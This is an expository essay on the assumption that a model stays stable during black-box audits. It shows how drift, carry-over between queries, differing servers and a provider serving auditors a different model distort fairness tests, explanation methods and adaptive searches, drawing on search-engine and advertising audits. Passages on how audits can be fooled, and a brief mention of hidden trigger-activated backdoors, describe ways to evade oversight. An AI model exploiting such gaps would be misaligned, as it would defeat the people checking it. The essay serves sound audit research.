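# The stability assumption in auditing black-box models

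## What an auditor assumes when questioning a model from outside

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. Regulators, researchers and journalists run such audits to look for discrimination, check a company's claims about its product, or find out which model a paid service actually uses. Most of these audits assume that the rule producing outputs from inputs stays the same throughout the audit, though few auditors write this down. This stability assumption covers the model, anything the system remembers, and the infrastructure that delivers its answers.

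An auditor might suspect that a hiring model, which reads a CV and answers "interview" or "reject", favours some names. To test this, she writes a CV under the name Anna Miller and makes a copy, changing only the name to Aisha Mahmoud. She sends both, then does the same with a few hundred more CVs. If Anna's CVs get more interviews than Aisha's, the name must be responsible, because nothing else differed. Social scientists used this design on human employers first. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, recount a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

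"Nothing else differed" is true only if the model also stayed the same. The auditor kept the CV fixed but had no control over the model. If somebody updated it between her submitting the CVs under the name Anna and those under Aisha, her result combines the effect of the name with the effect of the update.

Regulation can extend the stability assumption well beyond the audit itself. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that such a rule depends on the tool behaving much the same for that whole year, and calls the period over which a result stays true its "temporal validity". This requirement is separate from stability during the test, because an auditor can measure a tool correctly in an afternoon and the provider can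 still replace it months later, while the audit remains in force.

### What goes into one answer

Think of a single answer $y$ as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, w, h, s, a)$$

Here $x$ is the input, in this case the CV. The weights $w$ are the numbers set by training. The hidden state $h$ is anything the system stores and uses that the auditor cannot see, such as user history, memory or caches. The serving set-up $s$ includes the standing instructions the provider adds, the sampling settings, the filters, the numerical precision and the hardware. The caller's identity $a$ covers the account, the country and anything else that lets the provider tell callers apart. The output distribution is the whole distribution for one input.

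The auditor can see only the input $x$ she wrote, the output $y$ she received, and her own account. She cannot see what the provider infers from that account.

A change in $s$ can alter a model's behaviour more than a change in $w$. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, services in which a model edits and runs code for a developer. It tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, for instance with step-by-step reasoning on or off, and also tested versions with altered weights. Three of the honest configurations moved the agent's behaviour further from the default (median separations of 4.6 to 13.5 on a standardised scale) than three sets of altered weights did (1.7 to 3.1). On that evidence, an auditor who checks only that the weights are the same could miss the larger source of change.

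### Four conditions

Stability means that, during the audit, the output distribution changes only when $x$ changes. This requires four conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Nothing changes over time. The same CV has the same chance of an interview on Monday and on Friday. Any change over time in the output distribution for the same input is drift, whatever its cause. A provider can cause it by replacing the model or by editing one line of its standing instructions, and in either case the auditor goes on calling the same name.

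2. Earlier queries leave no trace. Suppose the hiring system recognises Aisha's CV as a near-copy of one it saw a minute ago and marks it down as a duplicate. Aisha then loses out for coming second, and the audit records a bias against her name. This influence of an earlier query on a later answer is carry-over. Sending each CV in a fresh session removes one kind of memory and may miss others. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, who examined how Google picks advertisements, stress that an outsider cannot reset such a system, so no second run is sure to start where the first one did.

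3. Every server behind the name behaves alike. An endpoint, the network address and model name through which a provider serves a model, can stand in front of many machines. If Anna's CV lands on one running the full model and Aisha's on one running a compressed copy, the auditor has compared two systems. Even identical weights are not quite enough here: *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that copies of the same model can look far apart to a statistical test when different software runs them.

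4. The provider serves the auditor what it serves everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses separate symbols for the model a platform exposes to its users and the model it exposes to the auditor, which is a good habit. When the two differ, the answers can be perfectly consistent and describe a model that no job applicant ever meets. The paper's real-world example is a joint study by Meta and independent scientists of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which drew criticism because the algorithm's behaviour before the audit did not match its behaviour during it. Nobody has to intend this. A provider that runs different set-ups for free and paying accounts would produce the same mismatch.

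Most of these assumptions are older than machine learning. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from the fact that nobody can observe one unit both with and without a treatment. If you give a fourth-grader the new arithmetic course, you never learn how the same child would have done on the old one. Scientists therefore assume that the response does not depend on when they measure it (temporal stability), that the earlier exposure has worn off (causal transience), or that two units respond alike (unit homogeneity). These correspond to the conditions about time, earlier queries and servers. Holland's everyday example is a light switch. When you flick it and the light comes on, you credit the switch, but only because the light had not been going on and off by itself beforehand. Holland says such assumptions are untestable, and that careful work can make them plausible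 but never certain. The condition about equal treatment has no counterpart in Holland's list, presumably because a light switch has no owner with a reason to treat users differently.

Lu and colleagues loosen the assumption by listing every configuration the provider may legitimately use and checking whether any single one explains all the answers. But they still assume that an honest provider stays in one configuration throughout the audit.

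### Random answers, changed models and untried inputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a stable model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but its output distribution must stay fixed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether samples from a service and from a reference copy could have come from the same distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies the same definition to one service at two different times. Under this definition, the two are equivalent only if their distributions match for every possible prompt.

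Suppose the hiring model answers "interview" with probability 0.7 for a certain CV, whichever name is on top, and the model never changes. If the auditor sends the CV once under each name, the two answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. Over a hundred pairs, she should expect about 42 disagreements, with each name favored in about half of them, even though the model has no bias or drift. The noise floor is how often answers differ when the same query is repeated under the same conditions. Until the auditor has measured it, she can infer very little from a changed answer.

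Matching answers are also weak evidence that the model has not changed. Suppose the auditor sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero, so that it should always pick the most probable one. For a strong CV, the model gives "interview" a probability of 0.9 before an update and 0.6 after it, so the auditor reads "interview" both times. The same update lowers the probability for a weaker CV from 0.55 to 0.4, and that applicant is now rejected, but the auditor did not resend that CV. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) quantifies this risk as how much the audited property, such as the gap in interview rates, can vary among all the models that would reproduce the auditor's recorded answers. If it can vary widely, the provider could switch to a much less fair model without changing any of those answers.

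Even if a model is stable, the auditor may ask the wrong questions. Suppose the hiring model keeps the same weights and set-up for a year, and the auditor tests it only on software engineers. It treats Anna and Aisha alike as engineers, but has always treated them differently as nurses. The auditor misses this because the sample of inputs is unrepresentative, not because the model drifted.

Auditors cannot completely rule out violations by sending more queries. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, note that the space of possible inputs is usually unbounded or orders of magnitude larger than any query budget, so an auditor who finds no violation has only a statistical guarantee. For example, if 1,000 CVs drawn at random from real applications show no unequal treatment, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in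 1,000 such applications would show it. That holds only for the population she sampled, and only while the model stays the same. Random sampling will also miss some failures almost by design, such as the backdoors mentioned by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

To the auditor, all three problems look like an answer that does not fit the earlier ones, but each needs a different check. Resending the same CV within minutes measures randomness. Resending it a month later tests for drift, if the auditor sends it enough times to distinguish drift from randomness. Finding what the original CVs missed requires new ones.

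### Why the auditor cannot simply look

The obvious remedy is to give the auditor more access. Casper and colleagues distinguish several degrees of it. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights. They also describe outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation and data.

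On this ladder, grey-box access makes stability easier to check, because an auditor who can read log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to words) would have seen 0.9 fall to 0.6. White-box access helps less than one might expect, because the auditor's copy of the weights never changes and gives her only $w$. The hidden state, the serving set-up and the treatment of different callers belong to the running service, so she needs the deployment details to check them.

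Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that regulators should grant auditors at least black-box access, because the same training data or code can yield many different models, whereas answers come from the actual system. That seems right, but they also say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", and contrast this with human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences to an auditor. This guarantee is too strong because it depends on all four conditions holding, and a provider that recognises the auditor's account can mislead the auditor as easily as a recruiter can.

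*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive even basic documentation of how a developer trained and deployed a model, and that the developer decides whether they get any access at all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often cannot verify the information they do get, and that they have days rather than weeks to work with it.

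Two proposals for better audits show how much inspection would involve. *Attestable Audits* (2025) would run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose hardware can certify what is running in it. The system would use cryptographic fingerprints to identify the weights and code, prevent memory from carrying over between queries, and let ordinary users confirm that their answers come from the model the auditor examined. These measures would cover $w$, $h$ and $a$, and part of $s$. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would cover changes over time by adding a signed, tamper-evident log of every change to the serving policies. Both proposals need the provider's cooperation.

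Without that cooperation, the auditor has only the answers, which cannot settle whether the model stayed the same. Tschantz and colleagues prove a similar result about whether a given input influences a given output. Suppose a black-box method is applied to a system's answers and correctly shows that the input matters. A second system could ignore its inputs and play back exactly those answers in the same order. The method would then give the same result for the second system, where it is false. The same argument applies to stability, because any list of answers from a hiring model that kept the same rule could also have come from one that changed its rule halfway through. Tschantz and colleagues respond by using probability instead of seeking certainty. They run many instances of each condition, assign them at random, and calculate how likely the observed difference would be if the input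 had no effect.

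## How a change in the model corrupts comparisons, and which methods are exposed

Suppose the hiring model offers an interview to 50 percent of the CVs under the name Anna (group A) and to 48 percent of the same CVs under the name Aisha (group B). The true gap is 2 points in A's favour. The auditor sends all of group A on Monday. On Tuesday the provider ships an update that adds 5 points to everyone's chances, and on Wednesday she sends group B. She records 50 percent for A and 53 percent for B, a 3-point gap in B's favour. She will report that the tool favours Aisha, although both versions favoured Anna by 2 points.

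Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two interview rates before the update and $d$ for the number of points it adds. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = p_A - (p_B + d) = (p_A - p_B) - d$$

The measured gap is the true gap plus a drift term, which is negative here because she tested B second. If she had tested B first, she would have measured a gap of plus 7.

Sending more CVs makes this worse. With 1,000 CVs per group, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is about 2.2 points, so a careful auditor would put little weight on a gap of minus 3 points. With 10,000 per group, the standard error is 0.7 points, and minus 3 is more than four standard errors from zero. The random error shrinks as the audit grows, but the drift stays at 5 points, so the wrong answer looks increasingly certain.

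The damage depends on how unevenly the update divides the two groups. If a share $a$ of group A's queries and a share $b$ of group B's come after it, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (p_A - p_B) + (a - b)\,d$$

Interleaving the groups (Anna, Aisha, Anna, Aisha and so on) makes $a$ and $b$ equal and removes the drift term. If the update arrives halfway through, A averages 52.5 percent and B 50.5 percent, so the gap is again +2 percentage points.

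Interleaving works in that case because the update affected both groups equally. Suppose instead that the update raises only B, from 48 to 53, while A stays at 50. The gap between A and B is +2 points before the update and −3 after it. An auditor who interleaves the groups and sends half her queries before the update measures the average, −0.5, which describes neither version. Her result also depends on when the update arrives. If it arrives after she has sent 60 percent of her queries, the two gaps cancel (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0) and she reports no gap, although both versions had one.

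The same problem arises in medicine in platform trials, which test several treatments against one shared control group and add new treatments along the way. Analysts can compare a treatment that joins late with control patients from before it joined, so the trial needs fewer patients. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) warns that trends over time can then bias the estimates. According to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021), an analysis can correct for this by giving each period its own baseline, provided the trend moved every arm of the trial by the same amount. The update that adds 5 points for everyone meets this condition, but for the update that raises only B, the auditor has to estimate the gap separately for each period.

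Some important audits have left the order of their queries unclear. Sweeney's month-long study of Google advertising found that searches for characteristically black first names brought up more ads with the word "arrest" than searches for characteristically white ones. Tschantz and colleagues note that the study gives no details of how Sweeney allocated names to browser sessions, and that Google's behaviour could depend on time. They saw no reason to think that a change at Google had affected the finding, but they had to assume a random order to analyse it.

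### Paired inputs and benchmark scores

Sending the two CVs of a pair back to back is an easy way to protect against drift, because a single update can then fall inside at most one pair. In an audit of 300 pairs, that pair can move the measured gap by at most a third of a percentage point. The other 299 pairs each compare two answers from the same version, although the average over all pairs can still mix two versions, as in the example where only B gains.

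Pairing CVs increases the risk of carry-over, where the first CV affects the result for the second. Suppose a duplicate filter lowers the interview rate of whichever CV comes second by 10 percentage points. If Anna's CV (A) always goes first, A's rate is 50% and B's falls from 48% to 38%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 12. Randomising the order within each pair spreads the penalty evenly, so A averages 45% and B 43%. This restores the 2-point gap, but both rates are 5 points too low.

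Benchmark scores from different dates have no such protection. Suppose model X scored 82 percent on a test in March and model Y scored 84 percent in September. Y's two-point lead holds in September only if X would still score 82, which nobody has checked. X's old score has the same role as the borrowed control patients. Running X again alongside Y solves the problem, but this is possible only until the provider retires X.

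An auditor who wants to measure the drift itself does not need the model to be stable, but she does need to keep the questions, sampling settings and marking the same. It is easy to forget that a language model used to grade the answers is also a served model and can change. If she is comparing March with September and has kept the March answers, she can have the September grader mark them again. Any difference between their old and new scores comes from the grader.

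The two designs combine well. In an audit of language models that choose startups to fund, Facchini kept the pitch constant, varied the founder, and repeated the test on three dates. Comparing founders within each date gives a gap free of drift between dates, and the change in that gap between dates measures how much the drift affected fairness.

### Explanations fitted to thousands of answers

An auditor may want to know why the model rejected one particular CV. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method for this called LIME, which needs nothing but queries. It makes thousands of variants of the CV by deleting words at random, sends each variant to the model, and records the answers. It then fits a simple linear formula, the surrogate, that predicts the model's answer from which words are present. The coefficient of each word serves as its contribution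 to the decision. Variants close to the original count for more in the fit, which minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate, $z$ is a variant of the CV $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. $D$ measures how far the variant is from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, the method first selects a few words and fits the formula to those. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes the same procedure for images, where variants mask patches of the picture.

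The formula contains a single $f$. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model running on their own laptop, 5,000 variants took under three seconds, so the model was not going to change during the run. An auditor who sends 5,000 queries to a remote service needs 83 minutes at one query per second, or five days with a limit of 1,000 a day. If the provider updates the model during that time, LIME fits the surrogate to answers from both the old $f$ and the new one as if they were one data set. Because LIME draws its variants at random, the result is roughly a blend of two explanations. Suppose the old version penalized the word "nurse" and the new one penalizes "part-time". If the update comes halfway through the queries, the surrogate will show both penalties at about half strength, a pattern that neither version had.

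SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. For an input with $M$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all the combinations of the other features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in $S$. In words, one adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive way of dividing credit with three properties they consider desirable. One of them, local accuracy, requires the baseline and the contributions to sum exactly to the model's output.

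Suppose a model scores a CV 30 with neither a degree nor work experience, 40 with the degree alone, 50 with the experience alone and 60 with both. The degree contributes 10 and the experience 20, which together with the baseline of 30 makes 60. If an update adds 5 points to every score after the auditor has made the first two queries, she records 30, 40, 55 and 65. The degree still gets 10, but the experience gets 25, although it was worth 20 in both versions. The baseline and contributions still add up to the score for both features, since 30 + 10 + 25 = 65. This property, local accuracy, holds for any four numbers, so checking it won't reveal that they came from two models.

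With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so auditors use an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which samples some of them and fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make this regression reproduce the Shapley values. The weights are largest for combinations with almost all or almost none of the features, and infinite for the full input and the empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the fit must match the scores for those two inputs exactly, which makes the results sensitive to an error in either score. If the auditor queries the complete CV first, and an update then adds 5 points to every later score, the contributions will sum to 5 points less than they should. The shortfall spreads evenly, so with ten features each loses half a point.

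Language models add randomness to this. The Shapley formula uses the value of most combinations several times, with plus and minus signs that cancel in the sum of the contributions. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that if the auditor asks the model afresh each time, the answers differ, the terms no longer cancel, and nothing guarantees the sum rule. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the rule. However, an auditor worried about drift can then no longer use a failed sum as a sign that something varied, because the sum always works out, as it did in the example.

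### Searches that build on earlier answers

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant who earns at least 60,000. An auditor knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 100,000, so she searches by bisection, testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the result rules out. She starts at 50,000, and the model rejects the application, so she concludes that the threshold is higher and stops searching below 50,000. The lender then lowers the threshold to 40,000. She tests 75,000, then 62,500, then 56,250, and the model approves each one because they are all above 40,000. After ten such approvals, she concludes that the threshold is between 50,000 and 50,049, although it was 60,000 when she started and is now 40,000.

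Her records contain no contradiction, because a stable model with a threshold just over 50,000 would also refuse 50,000 and approve every higher amount she tested. Further bisection will only add decimal places to that threshold. She can detect the problem with one more query by sending 50,000 again at the end, which the model will now approve. Anyone who runs such a search should retest both ends of the final range.

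Randomness can misdirect the search in the same way. If the model gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, a ten-step search has a 40 percent chance of at least one error, so each step needs several repeats as well.

Bisection is a simple case of an adaptive or "active" audit, in which the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. Each new answer rules out some of the models that fit the earlier answers. This relies on what *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* calls self-consistency, meaning that the platform never changes its answer to a query it has already answered. In an ordinary survey of random CVs, an outdated answer is one bad data point among thousands. In an adaptive audit, it can rule out the current model, and the auditor then uses all later queries to distinguish between models that the provider is not running.

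Adaptive audits can also make the same basic error in a less obvious way. Say the auditor of the hiring tool sends 50 CVs from each group, sees something odd in group B, and devotes 80 of her next 100 queries to it. The update that adds 5 points for everyone arrives between the two batches. Because 29 percent of A's queries but 62 percent of B's come after the update, the formula from the start of the section gives a gap of about 0.35 points when the true gap is 2. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns of this bias in medical trials when the share of patients going to each treatment shifts during the trial. Comparing the groups within each batch and then combining the two comparisons removes the bias.

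The gain from adaptive queries may not justify the extra risk. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves that when a platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee against a later switch of models than random sampling does. Its experiments suggest that the large models now in common use are nearly that flexible. The paper also notes that most published audits of web platforms are not adaptive.

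### Tests that stop early

Queries cost money, so an auditor may prefer to check the evidence after each answer and stop once it is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, built such a test for a rule that tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. After $t$ answers it computes

$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\text{highest likelihood of the answers if the gap exceeds 5 points}}{\text{highest likelihood of the answers if it does not}}$$

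The auditor declares a violation when the ratio reaches 16, declares compliance when it falls to about 0.21, and otherwise continues up to a limit of 4,000 queries.

They tried it on small neural networks that use American survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared predictions for men and women. When the true gap was 17.2 points, the auditor needed 191 queries on average and reached the right verdict in all 20 runs. When the gap was 9.2 points, she needed 2,349, and a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. They also compared men and women among those who actually earned more than $50,000. One network had a gap of 7.5 points on this measure, and 80 percent of the runs ended without a verdict.

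Pitsiorlas and colleagues kept every network fixed during the audit, and their test assumes one constant rate per group. Stopping early leaves little time for an update during the audit, since 191 queries take a few minutes. But audits run longest when the gap is close to the tolerance, and a small drift is then enough to change which verdict is correct. The network with a gap of 7.5 points, for example, would become compliant if the gap fell by 2.5 points. Stopping early also means that an auditor who cleared a model with a gap under 1 point, after an average of 1,257 queries, would miss an update at query 1,500.

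More informative answers can shorten the audit, which leaves less time for the model to drift. When the auditor could read the networks' raw scores, she needed 708 queries instead of 2,349 for the gap of 9.2 points. Raw scores did not help with the comparison among high earners, and a gap in raw scores is not quite the same as a gap in decisions.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that tolerates changes in the model. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. At each step she bets part of it on which group will get the higher score, then looks at one answer from each group, and her money becomes

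$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_A - Y_B)\bigr)$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the two answers, each between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ is the bet, which she must fix beforehand. If the model treats the groups equally on average, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. When she does reach 20, she declares the model unfair.

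Each bet in a betting test has to be fair only when it is made. The provider could therefore replace the model every day without raising the rate of false alarms, as long as every version treats the groups equally. Chugg and colleagues checked this by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept its false alarms within the promised limit. Permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce, lost their guarantee, even with a correction for repeated testing.

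The tradeoff is that the test can show that the tool was not fair throughout, but not which version was at fault or how large the gap was. Eventual detection is also guaranteed only if the gap persists, so the test may miss one that lasts only a week. Small gaps take a long time to find, since halving the gap more than quadruples the bound on the expected wait.

### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

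Random order balances the groups only on average. With 100 CVs per group and an update halfway through that adds 5 points to every score, the typical error in the comparison is about 0.35 points. Strict alternation nearly eliminates this error, but if the provider also alternates requests between two machines, Anna's always go to one and Aisha's to the other. Sending the CVs in pairs, with a coin toss for the order within each pair, avoids both problems. No ordering can correct the average when an update affects one group more than the other.

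Random order also doesn't stop queries from influencing one another. Tschantz and colleagues compared the Google ads collected by a browser running alone with those collected by a browser running alongside seven others. In one experiment, the first browser received 37 different ads and the second received 25, and three repetitions showed the same pattern. They argue that random assignment still allows an auditor to show that an input has some effect, but many common statistical methods also require that sessions not affect one another.

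An auditor can watch for drift by resending the same reference prompts throughout the audit. If the model answers "interview" about half the time, she needs roughly 1,570 reference answers before an update and as many after it for an 80 percent chance of noticing a shift of 5 points. Reference CVs drawn only from group A would not reveal an update that raises the interview rate only for group B. If she finds a change and can date it, she can split her data there and report plus 2 for the old version and minus 3 for the new one, each with a larger random error because it rests on fewer answers.

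A shorter collection window is less likely to include an update. If a provider updates its service once a month on average, at unpredictable times, an audit that lasts one day has about a 3 percent chance of including an update, and one that lasts 30 days has a 63 percent chance. But sending the queries closer together makes carry-over more likely and the auditor easier to detect, and results from a single day may not hold the following month.

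Some audits also cannot be completed in a short window. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that a comprehensive audit can take several months because engineers, lawyers and compliance staff must all take part. They propose allowing updates that preserve the property under audit. The owner tells the auditor which family of models it may move to, and she works out which members of that family have the same gap between groups as the model she tested. The update that adds 5 points for everyone would qualify because it leaves the gap at 2, even though it changes many answers. This seems more realistic than a complete freeze, but it requires the owner to disclose its plans. The auditor must also still be careful about the order of her tests, because the same update produced the gap of minus 3 at the start of this section.

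None of these remedies helps if the provider serves the auditor a different model from everyone else.

The table sets out how much each method depends on the four conditions.

| Method | Nothing changes over time | Earlier queries leave no trace | Every server behaves alike | The auditor gets what others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs, sent back to back | Essential for the seconds within a pair; for the whole audit if the result is to describe one version | Essential, since pairs are near-copies; a random order within pairs evens out a simple penalty for coming second | Differences add noise, and bias if they line up with the groups | Essential |
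| Benchmark scores from different dates | Essential between the dates, for the grader as well; if drift is the question, for everything except the model | Matters if the service stores earlier test questions | Essential, since each date may reach different machines | Essential; well-known test questions are easy to recognise |
| LIME and SHAP | Essential for the whole run of queries | Essential, since the variants overlap heavily | Differences blend several explanations into one | Essential; CVs with missing words look unlike real ones |
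| Boundary search | Essential from the first query to the last | Essential | Essential; one deviating answer can misdirect the search | Essential; a run of near-identical applications is conspicuous |
| Other adaptive audits | Essential, since old answers decide later queries | Essential | Essential, for the same reason as in a boundary search | Essential |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | Essential until the test stops | Essential, since the test treats answers as independent | Random routing is tolerable; routing that shifts over time acts like drift | Essential |
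| Betting test | Not essential for avoiding false alarms, if every version is fair; detection needs a lasting gap | Essential insofar as carry-over could favour one group | Random routing is tolerable if every server treats the groups equally | Essential |

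## Search engines, advertising and TikTok: auditing systems that remember

In 2012, a person in Boston who searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got links to the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as in Boston, because Google used the first search to interpret the second. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues had to deal with this carry-over in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), where they measured how often Google and Bing show people different results for the same query because of who they are. They collected their data in autumn 2012 and spring 2013.

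Two people can also see different results for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Hannák and colleagues list several sources of this noise. Search engines constantly update their web index, and their data centres may hold slightly different copies of it. Search engines also alter some results to test whether people click more. They guess the searcher's location from the network address, which distorts tests of anything other than location.

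### Waiting, lockstep and a duplicate account

To find out how long carry-over lasts, Hannák and colleagues opened two browsers. In one they searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring". In the other they searched only for "touring". When the wait was shorter than 10 minutes, the two "touring" pages shared an average of seven of their ten results, and the first browser's page included results about Turing tests. After 10 minutes the effect disappeared. Other pairs of queries behaved similarly, so the team waited 11 minutes between searches in all its experiments. For a list of 120 queries, the waits added up to 22 hours. Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that says it doesn't track its users, showed no carry-over.

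The effect was still there more than a decade later. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, searched for "best pizza places", then for train tickets to Manchester, and then for pizza again. The second pizza search returned a result about Manchester, which was gone 10 minutes later. The result also appeared in a private browsing window, although they had made the Manchester search in an ordinary one. Opening a private window is not enough to reset Google, which may have linked the two windows by their shared network address.

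Hernandes and Corsi left out the 11-minute wait between queries because the same check found no carry-over in Google's News tab, which they were studying. The wait was also impractical, since sending 2,298 queries five times each would have taken 88 days on a single machine. Leaving it out was probably reasonable, but they tried the check with only two searches, "best pizza places" and "traffic".

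Hannák and colleagues controlled the other sources of noise mostly by making them the same for every account. All accounts sent the same query at the same moment, so an index update reached them all at once and the team did not need to interleave the groups. The accounts also had the same recent searches, so any carry-over that lasted beyond the 11 minutes would affect them equally. The team sent all queries to one fixed server address to avoid comparing two data centres, and sent them from neighbouring network addresses so that Google would place every account in the same location.

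The auditors could not switch off the search engines' own experiments, so they measured the remaining noise with a duplicate account. To test whether gender affected the results, for example, they created a male account, a female account, an account marked "other", and a second female account identical to the first. Any difference between the two female accounts must be noise, which sets the noise floor. Suppose the two female accounts differ in 6 results out of 100, and the male account differs from a female one in 7. The auditors can then attribute at most about one result in 100 to gender.

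A duplicate account can miss noise that affects only the account it is compared with. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that nine of them received British search results, probably because a location database had their addresses wrong. If an auditor had put both female accounts on the other machines and the male account on one of these nine, she would have measured a low noise floor and a large, false effect of gender. The team stopped using the machines.

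### What they found on Google and Bing

To measure personalisation for real people, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers each ran 80 searches through a server the team controlled. Whenever a search passed through, two new accounts with almost no history sent the same query at the same time. The team then compared the results position by position:

$$\text{personalisation} = P(\text{user} \neq \text{control}) - P(\text{control}_1 \neq \text{control}_2)$$

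The second term is the noise floor. Averaged over all positions on the page, the difference was 11.7 percentage points for Google and 15.8 for Bing. Much of the personalisation on Google came from location, so people who searched for a chain of shops got results for nearby branches.

In the Google study, the recruits' searches went to Google's unencrypted page for technical reasons, while the control accounts used the encrypted one. The team tested the effect of this difference in a week-long pilot, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results two pages share by the number of distinct results on both, so that identical pages score 1. Two encrypted browsers scored 0.998 on average, but an encrypted and an unencrypted one scored 0.95. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore come from the encryption, and the duplicate control cannot detect this, because both control accounts were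 encrypted. But Google also switched off some personalisation on the unencrypted page, which would make 11.7 too low. Hannák and colleagues concluded that encryption mattered less than noise, but their numbers support this only for the order of the results, not for which results appeared.

They then used fake accounts to find out what triggers personalisation. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. Age, gender and type of browser made no difference, and neither did 30 days of searching, clicking on results or visiting websites like a member of a particular group, such as people on high incomes. The team suggests that the 10-minute carry-over may have been the only way either engine used a person's history, though they could not rule out an effect from longer histories.

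Time affected Google's results about as much as location did. When accounts in different states sent the same query at the same moment, their results had an average Jaccard index of 0.91. When one account repeated a query the next day, the index was about 0.9. An auditor who tested Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday would have found a difference even if Google had ignored location. Hannák and colleagues warn that their findings may be accurate only "for a small time window" and recommend repeating the measurements periodically.

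### Why waiting does not work for advertising

Google's advertising system used a person's history for much longer than 10 minutes. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 websites most popular with women, and another the 100 most popular with men. They kept checking the settings page where Google shows what it has inferred about a visitor. A gender appeared after a little over 30 hours for both browsers. An auditor who stopped after an afternoon would have concluded that Google was not inferring gender from browsing.

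The auditor also cannot reset the system and start again. Deleting her cookies does not remove what Google has stored or undo what advertisers and other users have done since her first run.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that no black-box method can establish with certainty either that a system uses a piece of information or that it ignores it. Suppose an auditor tries a hundred browsing histories, sees no change in the ads, and concludes that browsing has no effect. Another system could show the same ads for all hundred histories and different ads for the next one. The researchers' randomised experiments can therefore show that an effect is very likely, but not that there is none.

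Tschantz and colleagues tested whether each ad could count as a separate observation in an experiment. They opened two browsers at the same time and had each reload a page of the *Chicago Tribune* 200 times, once a minute. Each browser received one kind of ad for a while and then switched to another kind. They suggest that Google was assigning visitors to pools of ads and moving them from pool to pool. Ads within one phase are not independent, so 200 reloads contain far less information than 200 separate visitors would. For this reason, they randomised browsers rather than individual ads.

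Browsers affected one another even though each kept its cookies in a separate folder. In the first comparison, a browser running alone received 37 different ads, and one running alongside others received 25. The three repeats gave 46 and 33, 58 and 47, and 57 and 52. The last difference is small, but the browser running alone received more different ads in all four comparisons. An auditor therefore needs a test that does not assume browsers are independent.

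### The permutation test, step by step

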